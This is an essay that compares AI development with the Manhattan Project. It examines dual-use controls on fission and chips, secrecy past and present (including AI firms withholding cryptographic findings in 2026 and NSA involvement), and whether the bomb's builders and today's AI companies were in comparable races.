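The contrast between a general-purpose technology and a single weapon arises partly because it compares all of AI with one application of nuclear fission. Fission also powers reactors, which make radioactive isotopes for medicine and research. In 1946 Oak Ridge began sending isotopes to hospitals from a reactor that had made plutonium for the bomb project. Mallory Stewart, a former US official responsible for arms control, notes that the nuclear age brought new medicines and other useful technologies, and thinks AI might do the same (Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). It would be fairer to compare AI with fission, or a particular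 AI weapon with the bomb.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that fission isn't inherently a weapon, but they answer that weapons have been by far its most important use in world politics, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI's most common uses will probably be commercial, and many of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, will involve no weapon. This shows that AI has a much wider range of uses than fission, but not that its most common uses will be its most important. Most uses of chemistry, for example, are harmless, but governments still had to ban chemical weapons.

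The better argument is about whether anyone can separate the harmful uses from the rest. Nuclear technology has a physical bottleneck, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium containing only a few per cent uranium-235, whereas a uranium bomb normally needs around 90%. A country can therefore generate nuclear electricity without having bomb material, and inspectors can measure enrichment and count fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, according to Klyman and Piliero. In return for fuel, these countries agree to avoid the processes that lead to a bomb.

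Klyman and Piliero overstate the case when they say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium from spent fuel have "no peaceful purpose". France extracts plutonium to make new fuel for its power stations, and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Keeping civilian work separate from military work has required constant monitoring, but inspectors at least have a material to look for.

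The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip. Klyman and Piliero see an important similarity here because few developers have the computing power needed to build AI models, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for AI Frontiers, think the comparison fails because smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, other countries may learn to make their own, and better software lets developers do more with the chips they have. They describe the international system for limiting nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get.

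Their argument shows that some chips get past controls, but so has some uranium, and imperfect controls can still cause delay. A more fundamental difficulty is that the same chips can train a medical system or a hacking tool. Inspectors can infer something about a country's intentions from its enriched uranium, since ordinary power stations don't need it at 90%. They can infer much less from a warehouse of chips. Governments can limit who builds powerful AI by controlling chips, but they will find it hard to allow civilian uses while blocking military ones, as they try to do with fission.

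Another difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a state that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, and a state that wants a second bomb has to make more. Training the original model took thousands of scarce chips, but running a copy takes far fewer.

### One blast or many disruptions

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI lacks the bomb's all-or-nothing value. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude old bomb changes how other states treat its owner. An AI system's military value depends on how good it is compared with everyone else's. They say superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

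Stewart also says in Angry Planet that weapons programmes change, but the underlying capacity of a nuclear weapon does not evolve as AI does. The bomb's early history was less stable than this suggests, since within nine years of Hiroshima the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful. But each step took a new design and new factories, and bombs already in storage did not change. AI companies can improve a product that millions of people already use, so a regulator may finish testing one version after everyone has moved on to the next.

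Two other security scholars, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, keep the nuclear comparison but prefer to liken AI to nuclear winter. Their essay appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation also posted it (CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*). They object to comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, as the 2023 statement on extinction seemed to do. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests far from any explosion. They argue that AI is already setting off chains of disruption through disinformation, polarisation and fake media.

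The nuclear winter comparison addresses a weakness in each of the other two. The grid's effects are diffuse but not catastrophic, while the bomb's catastrophe happens at an obvious time and place. Nuclear winter is a catastrophe that spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. However, it begins with a nuclear war, which nobody could fail to notice, and AI's disruptions may have no such beginning. The examples that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack give are also much less severe than famine. Their comparison works best as a warning about how harm might spread, and is little help in judging how bad it would be.

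### Can a poor likeness still be useful?

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI in a table, and judge the differences more significant. Counting won't settle whether the two are comparable, because the totals are equal and whether a difference matters depends on what the comparison is used for.

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works on governing AI in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private companies lead its development. Her central argument is that nuclear history can still be useful, because much of what scholars take from it doesn't depend on a close likeness between AI and nuclear weapons.

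Some scholars borrow concepts from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states are deterred from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. Other scholars look for policies that failed, or that would fail with AI. Several have studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material, and concluded that a copy of it would struggle to monitor software, so the comparison is useful here for showing how the technologies differ. Nuclear history can also lend credibility to bold proposals. Governments in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international authority, which gives a similar proposal for AI a precedent.

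Hatz's selection of works favours her conclusion, though. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to inform AI governance, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. A scholar who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to write a study that qualified. The review is good evidence of how people can use nuclear history, but not of how many experts think they should. Hatz also reports a limit acknowledged in the works. The world has gone through the invention of nuclear weapons only once, so nobody can tell which parts of the story would happen again.

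Her defence does little to support the comparisons AI executives and officials make. A scholar who asks why inspections worked for uranium, and whether they would work for chips, learns from the differences between the two technologies. Wright claims that they are alike when he says that the United States is at the start of a new Manhattan Project, so those differences weaken his claim.

Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, uses the history more carefully in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). He says that the analogy between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly", as does any simplistic use of the Manhattan Project as a model. He then recommends drawing on institutions that survive from the project and now belong to the Department of Energy. The national laboratories have large computers and long experience of secret and dangerous work,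 which would make them just as useful for AI if nobody had compared it to the bomb.

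## Does the contrast between wartime secrecy and public product launches hold?

Until 6 August 1945, the US government treated even its interest in building an atomic bomb as top secret. Revealing that interest was in principle punishable by death, according to Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy. AI companies publicize their products as widely as they can, and more than a billion people use AI. The contrast holds for the existence and purpose of the work, but AI companies do hide their methods and unreleased results. In December 2026, two of them withheld a discovery, much as physicists withheld papers on fission in 1940.

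Wellerstein notes the paradox that nobody could have called publicly for the original Manhattan Project. This applies to Energy Secretary Wright, who announced a new one at a news conference. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is closer to the original project, because he was sounding out a powerful man in private. But OpenAI announced its founding that December, which General Groves's security staff would not have allowed.

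### Fission began as world news

Rhodes reminded Patel that the physics behind the bomb was not secret at first. A German chemistry journal published the discovery of fission, Nature and the American journals followed, and newspapers around the world ran headlines about it. The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read the news in the middle of a haircut, ran to his laboratory and reproduced the reaction with equipment from the shelf. One of Oppenheimer's students told Rhodes that within a week of the news reaching Berkeley, Oppenheimer had a rather bad drawing of a bomb on his blackboard.

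AI researchers also began by publishing their work, and they continued for much longer. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper. In 2020 OpenAI published its curves relating performance to scale. But its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons.

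In *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article for Physics Today, Weart separates two motives for withholding results. For centuries scientists have held back results until they were ready to publish, so that nobody could use a hint to beat them to the next discovery. Szilard wanted physicists to hold back results because the results were dangerous. Most of what AI companies hide from one another seems to fit the first motive, with far more money at stake. A company may also sincerely worry about danger, but outsiders have trouble telling which motive mattered more, because either could lead it to leave the same details out of a report.

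Some developers still publish a great deal. Several Chinese companies release their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the models. The companies usually keep their training data private, so the weights alone aren't enough to repeat the training. Even so, people who download them get a working system and not just the idea for one, which is all that physics journals gave their readers in 1939.

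### How physicists agreed to stop publishing

In 1935, before anyone knew about fission, Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. When he patented his ideas to gain some control over their use, they suspected him of wanting money. The heads of AI companies met a similar suspicion when they asked for regulation, but unlike Szilard, they had companies to protect.

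After the news of fission, Szilard approached Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. People who disagree about the dangers of AI often divide the same way.

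By mid-March 1939 groups at Columbia and in Paris had separately found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. That month German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority vote. The Columbia group asked the Physical Review, the main American journal, to delay the group's papers. Szilard's friends then sent a plan to colleagues in Paris and Britain. Under the plan, physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

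Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team thought a bomb was many years away, if it ever came. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if a rival published first. They kept publishing, and the plan collapsed. An AI company deciding whether to withhold a result must weigh most of the same considerations.

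The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only after more than another year and the outbreak of war. Open Library lists a collection of letters about these voluntary limits, written mostly by the physicist Gregory Breit and the Physical Review's editor, John Tate. The correspondents also included Fermi and Szilard.

From the spring of 1940, Szilard's 1939 scheme to withhold results worked as he had intended, and American physicists kept back two especially important findings. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, and Louis Turner had realised that a reactor could make plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that December and sent two letters to the Physical Review, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a review of Wellerstein's book in Inference.

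Keeping Fermi's carbon result secret may have done some good. German physicists made their own measurements of graphite, a form of carbon, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's result might have corrected them. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered to a German programme that never had the resources to build a bomb.

Foreign physicists noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing. One of them, Georgi Flerov in the Soviet Union, wrote to Stalin about uranium in April 1942. In Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes the Manhattan Project as secret from the American public but known to the country's adversaries.

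### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

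The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

No historian appears to have compared this statement with the physicists' silence of 1940, but in both cases the discoverers decided that a result was too dangerous to print. They also had the same trouble keeping it secret. A general can hide a battle plan indefinitely, but any scientist in any country might rediscover a fact of nature, and *Restricted Data* examines how a state can keep such a fact secret. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the weaknesses "have always existed" and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two companies had already found weaknesses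 independently, just as Columbia and Paris had both found the neutrons. Such secrecy can delay others, but probably not for long.

The companies did, however, announce that they had something to hide, which the physicists had tried to avoid. This helps rivals, who now know that some widely used cryptography has undiscovered flaws and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look for them. The United States similarly showed every other government that an atomic bomb would work when it bombed Hiroshima.

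The companies had a better reason to speak than the physicists would have had. The public could not have acted on a warning about uranium in 1940, because nobody could protect a city from an atomic bomb. Banks and software companies in 2026 can replace the weak cryptography, but a warning only works if it reaches the people who run the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans.

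By then, complete silence was hardly possible. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusion before the joint statement. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, had urged faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The statement was partly meant to calm people, and a US official added that "people don't need to hoard food".

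Anthropic had also been publishing similar findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On the Monday before the joint statement, the company reported a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers examined it and said it wasn't practical. Outsiders can't check the withheld findings this way, so they have to rely on the companies and the few officials who have seen them.

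Publishing harmless results and withholding dangerous ones requires somebody to recognise the dangerous ones, which physicists found difficult in 1939. Bohr, Fermi and the French team all doubted that a bomb was likely soon, and they were right about the only kind they had considered, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They had not yet thought seriously about separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and nobody had discovered plutonium. A result that looks harmless to a company today could likewise become dangerous when someone combines it with another.

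The physicists chose to stay silent in 1940, but in 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have asked AI companies for silence. In a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic had done so in October. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

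The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the Reuters source is right, Anthropic endorsed this argument about two months after stopping such research itself. The passage makes more sense as an objection to the NSA's policy than as an account of what the company was doing.

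### How the state took over the secret

The physicists' own censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication", according to *Restricted Data*, as quoted in World Beyond War's *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*. Once the Army ran the project, secrecy extended far beyond scientific papers.

Groves relied heavily on compartmentalisation, the rule that workers learn only what their own tasks require. This rule and the use of code words kept most of the workforce ignorant of the bomb. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that scientists there had to discuss one another's problems to solve them.

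In 1943 the Office of Censorship also asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and most complied. At first officials wanted to keep information from Germany. Later they also worried that an early announcement would reduce the bomb's psychological effect on Japan.

Roosevelt's discretionary funds hid the early spending from Congress, but some members noticed how much labour and material the project was using. According to Wellerstein, officials scolded those who tried to investigate and sent them away. The most famous was Senator Harry Truman, who received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the House floor unless officials told him the secret, but eventually relented. Officials finally told a few politicians, whom they expected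 to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

No AI company has powers like these, but the NSA may be about to claim some of them. Reuters's sources said the agency was considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a rule that it see significant findings first. It might also limit how commercial users can use AI to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees on secret government contracts, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

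Altman told a podcast that encryption is something of a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. He did not extend this to the rest of AI research. If the NSA gets its way, AI cryptography will have moved from voluntary secrecy towards state control within months, roughly as nuclear physics did between 1940 and 1942.

### What the secrecy cost

Wellerstein blames wartime secrecy for hiding how far the project overran Bush's estimate. This problem hardly applies to AI. The largest technology companies have to report their capital spending to shareholders, and investors have already punished them for that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and would then have to publish their accounts.

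The lack of thought about the postwar world was more serious. In May 1945 the secretary of war appointed a small group, the Interim Committee, to consider what would happen at the end of the war. After Hiroshima it worked mainly on publicity and on a bill for controlling atomic energy at home, which Congress rejected almost at once because it gave the military too insulated a role. The committee considered international affairs only vaguely. American policy came to rest on the belief in a single atomic "secret" and a U.S. monopoly that could last a long time, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

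Historians, legislators and the public have argued about AI's long-term effects for years, which they could not have done if OpenAI had been as secret as Los Alamos. But they argue mostly about the models they can use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-author Charlotte Stix call companies' internal AI development a serious threat to society in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025). The cryptographic discoveries, for example, came from models that the public had never used. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer.

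Soviet spies also infiltrated the project despite its secrecy. Wellerstein writes that the secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress and the American public, "but not Joseph Stalin". Germany and Japan remained largely ignorant of it, but he attributes this mainly to their weak intelligence work in the United States and notes that they missed several prominent leaks.

Barak, drawing on Rhodes, says the Soviet programme gained a great deal from the details its spies took about implosion and reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Rhodes estimates that such details probably saved the programme two years. But secrecy about the general idea of a bomb did not prevent an arms race. This suggests that AI companies are right to put more effort into guarding methods than into hiding what their models can do.

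AI companies may not be able to keep their work secret. American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work on cryptography, according to VandeHei, who points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. The Army protected the Manhattan Project with fences, armed guards and its own counter-intelligence staff, and even followed Oppenheimer, yet it missed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who passed detailed information to the Soviets. A commercial company is unlikely to do much better against a determined state. Still, two years is longer than most estimates of American AI companies' lead over their rivals, so even imperfect secrecy could be worthwhile.

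### What the government told the public

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government released a technical history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics of fission, which scientists had known before the war. It also explained what the factories were for and how the work was organised, which had been secret a week earlier. It left out how implosion worked. The project's leading scientists and officers had urged Truman to release the report. *Restricted Data* observes that no other country has done anything similar.

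The report's supporters wanted citizens to know enough to debate atomic energy. They also wanted to protect the remaining secrets by showing everyone who had worked on the project what they could now discuss. *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb* (Drollette, 2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how the project also co-opted journalists and presented a benign picture of atomic power that minimised the suffering in the bombed cities.

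AI companies do something similar when they launch a model. They publish long documents about its abilities and risks but say little about how they made it, and they write these accounts themselves. A public launch can also be partial. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Unlike most workers at Oak Ridge, who did not know about the bomb, customers knew that the restricted abilities existed.

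The postwar openness had firm limits. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists in Philadelphia wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile, and how it soon became a test of what scientists could say in public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the new Atomic Energy Commission power over "restricted data", a sweeping category of nuclear information. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book in Physics Today, calls the resulting system powerful but "messy, inconsistent, and often self-defeating".

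In 2026 the US government has been telling the public less about AI. In June it reportedly directed the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models to stop publishing reports on what those models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing models by the start of August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

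Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, for which officials claimed several exemptions, including one for information classified for national security. The group had also asked what legal authority the framework rests on.

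The group still knows far more than Representative Engel could have learned in 1943. It knows the title, date and length of the document, and it can challenge the refusal in court. A government may have good reasons to hide how it tests a model for dangerous abilities. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know what the companies have agreed to or which law applies.

VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realises, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the cryptographic discoveries. He relies on unnamed people and doesn't identify the models. If his account is accurate, some of the government's decisions about AI are now as hidden as the companies' methods.

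Wellerstein thought in 2013 that very few modern projects even resembled the Manhattan Project. He suggested the NSA's surveillance programmes, which had just come to light, as a possible exception because of their scope and secrecy. The NSA's review of AI models is much smaller than the Manhattan Project and builds nothing, but it is more like the wartime secrecy than anything Altman or Wright had in mind when they made the comparison.

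## Were the bomb's builders in a race, and are AI companies in the same kind of race?

The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead of them. Germany was barely trying to build one, and the Allies learned this before they had a bomb of their own. Energy Secretary Wright is therefore referring to a one-sided race when he says the United States must win the AI race as it won the first Manhattan Project.

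### Why the Allies feared a German bomb

The physicists had good reasons to worry. Hahn and Strassmann had found fission in Berlin nine months before the war in Europe began. Germany had been the heartland of modern physics, as Martin and Halina put it, and Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker stayed there when many of their colleagues fled. According to HistoryNet, the Germans quickly rebuilt a heavy water plant in Norway after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. Heavy water can slow the neutrons in a reactor, so the repairs made the German programme look serious.

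Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb programme when they wrote the first British proposal for a bomb in 1940. Their memorandum warned that the weapon would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still thought Britain needed one as a counter-threat, because it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the same weapon. Tallarita quotes both passages.

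Allied intelligence couldn't settle the matter. Rhodes told Patel that nobody had the technology to watch a rival from a distance, so the Allies needed a spy or a mole, and "we didn't have that". The Americans were also slow to start looking. The Manhattan Project didn't open a London office to help trace up to fifty German nuclear scientists until December 1943, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Army had taken over the bomb work more than a year earlier.

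In Rhodes's telling, one clue did arrive that year, when Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark with a rough sketch that Heisenberg had given him and showed it to the physicists at Los Alamos. The sketch appeared to show a reactor, which would have made a very poor bomb, and Hans Bethe asked whether the Germans were trying to "throw a reactor down on us".

### What Germany was doing

By the end of 1942, the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built anything like Oak Ridge or Hanford.

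Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. They put its wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion spent on the V-2 rocket. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the army received orders to stop research that wouldn't produce results in time, and it handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. The introduction and conclusion of a February 1942 army report praised plutonium as an explosive, but the technical chapters recorded no work on it. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a sound description of a bomb to base a decision on.

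Historians still argue about whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker (2009), in *The Nazi Nuclear Program*, wrote that Germany had the scientists, the resources and the will, but that its leaders "did not really try". In a later book he concluded that the answer depends on what trying means, because the state made no industrial effort but the scientists did what they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject the claim that the scientists did what they could, because the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function. Both sides agree that there was no large programme, so the dispute hardly affects the question of a race, though it matters a great deal for Heisenberg's reputation.

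Still, the early fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. But that summer Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon.

In November 1944, the Alsos Mission, an Army unit that followed the troops into Europe to look for German nuclear work, seized the papers of physicists at the university in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation on American nuclear intelligence also dates this discovery to 1944. The capture of the German laboratories and scientists in 1945 confirmed Goudsmit's conclusion.

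### Mission creep

When Goudsmit made his finding, the Manhattan Project still lacked enough material for a bomb. The first reactor at Hanford had started in late September, then shut down temporarily because of reactor poisoning, and Hanford's first batches of plutonium reached Los Alamos around February 1945. K-25, the largest uranium plant at Oak Ridge, first received uranium gas in January 1945. The project's original justification therefore disappeared while its leaders could still have slowed down or stopped. Joseph Rotblat left, but the other scientists carried on.

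Wellerstein uses the term "mission creep" to describe how a deterrent against Germany became a weapon that officials assumed they would use on Japan. Secrecy hid the change. When scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about it towards the end, nobody in power took their proposals seriously.

Wellerstein stresses that the shift was gradual. In a passage that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes, he adds that the shift makes scientists such as Szilard seem to have changed their minds. Szilard campaigned for the bomb in 1939 and against its use in 1945, but his opinions had changed less than the bomb's purpose.

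The official record confirms that the shift was gradual. On 5 May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project for the military discussed where to drop the first bomb, and most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They preferred Japan partly because they feared that German physicists would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than the Japanese would. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might, after mature consideration, use the bomb against the Japanese. Both discussions came before the news from Strasbourg, which helps to explain why that news changed so little. Popp and colleagues add that the project's cost and complexity had given it immense momentum by 1944.

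OpenAI has changed rivals too. In the May 2015 email in which Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing the technology, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Ten years later, when OpenAI's president stood beside Wright at Oak Ridge, the race was between nations rather than companies. Altman may have meant what he wrote, as the physicists meant what they said about Hitler. But an organisation built to compete with one rival can easily find another, and people who joined because of the first may not notice when that reason no longer applies.

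### The builders' reasons, then and now

In Rhodes's book, Tallarita, who teaches law and is not a nuclear historian, found two of the main reasons the physicists had for building the bomb. Some physicists believed that nobody could stop a discovery, and others believed that the enemy would build the bomb first. In the 2015 email, Altman gave both reasons for developing AI.

Tallarita's best example of someone who felt trapped by this reasoning is James Chadwick. In the spring of 1941, Chadwick realised that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", and that some country would build it. He began taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he told an interviewer that he had never stopped. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

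Tallarita adds two reasons that have less to do with rivals. Governments came to treat the weapons as a mark of national standing, which made them hard to give up. And people who understood the danger could not quite believe in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy said in a 1904 lecture that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he thought this unlikely. Tallarita admits to the same failing. He read about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about them, but the dangers have not meaningfully affected his own life choices.

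The resemblance is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI researchers have read the same book. Some of them may sound like the physicists because they learned from them how to describe their own situation. The argument also isn't sound just because people are making it again. In 1940 it persuaded some very clever people that Germany would build the bomb, and Germany did not.

The idea of a race may have been right in the longer run, since Rhodes thinks the bomb would have come without the war, if more slowly. He named five countries that had started thinking about a weapon: France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and even Japan. But only the United States, with British help, paid for the factories during the war, and the Soviet Union later had help from its spies. These examples show that several countries wanted a bomb, but they are little evidence of how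 soon any of them would have had one without the Manhattan Project.

In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak guesses that the delay would have been several years, after which several countries would probably have built the bomb together. He uses this to argue that a pause in AI is unlikely to make a long-term difference. But a delay of several years might have mattered for the bomb. Stalin died in March 1953, so if the bomb had first appeared after that, the Soviet Union would have had different leaders, and there would perhaps have been no world war in which to use it. The delay might also have led to a race among five governments. We can't know which would have happened, and Rhodes's claim is compatible with either outcome, so it doesn't support the argument that a technology must come quickly because it must come eventually.

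### Is anyone as frightened as the physicists were?

The last difference Martin and Halina see between AI and the Manhattan Project is urgency. The bomb's builders saw Nazism as an immediate threat to their existence, and they were "scared to death of what would happen if they failed". Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that concerns about AI "don't quite reach that scale". They found it hard to see how such concerns could, because nobody could specify the goal of an AI project as exactly as a physicist could specify a bomb.

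Officials now talk as if the race with China were urgent. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, opens by describing the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. Treasury Secretary Bessent said it would be "game over" if America lost. But the Manhattan Project's situation was very different. In 1942 Germany was at war with the United States and occupied most of Europe, and many of the project's scientists had fled from it and left relatives behind. The United States and China are rivals who trade with each other. Martin and Halina are still right about the threat from a foreign enemy.

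Martin and Halina did not foresee how much AI researchers would come to fear the technology. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and had earlier worked for OpenAI, resigned in September 2026. In a post that Philbrick (2026) quotes in Slate, Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The existential threat he describes is at least as great as any the physicists imagined. His fear also answers Martin and Halina's point about specificity, since he didn't need an exact description of superintelligence to be afraid of it.

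But fear of Hitler made almost everyone at Los Alamos want to finish sooner. Coxon left out of fear of what would happen if the AI companies succeeded, while others who share that fear stay because they would rather a careful company got there first. An AI company therefore can't count on fear to unite its staff, as General Groves could for most of the war.

AI companies are also racing one another, which has no counterpart in the wartime bomb project. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors even if China does nothing.

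### Rivals who publish their scores

The clearest difference between the two races seems to be how much competitors know about each other's progress. AI developers can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, whereas Rhodes says the Allies "didn't know where the Germans were." The wartime physicists had more information than he suggests, though, so the difference is a little smaller than his remark implies.

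German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb programme would have needed. Peierls followed this literature from Britain for the first few years. According to Popp and colleagues, he saw signs of some atomic research but "no crash program", and was mostly reassured. Klaus Fuchs, the future Soviet spy, read a German paper of November 1941 on separating isotopes and thought it had little practical value. Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from the fact that Heisenberg had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays.

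None of this could prove that Germany had no secret programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Major Furman, who handled intelligence on the German bomb, about a newly published German paper on uranium. If the paper was genuine, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that the ignorance it showed might be faked. Fuchs had also wondered whether the paper on isotopes was a "blind". Wrongly trusting such papers could have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb. The Americans seem never to have studied the German journals systematically, so they entered the race without using all the evidence they had.

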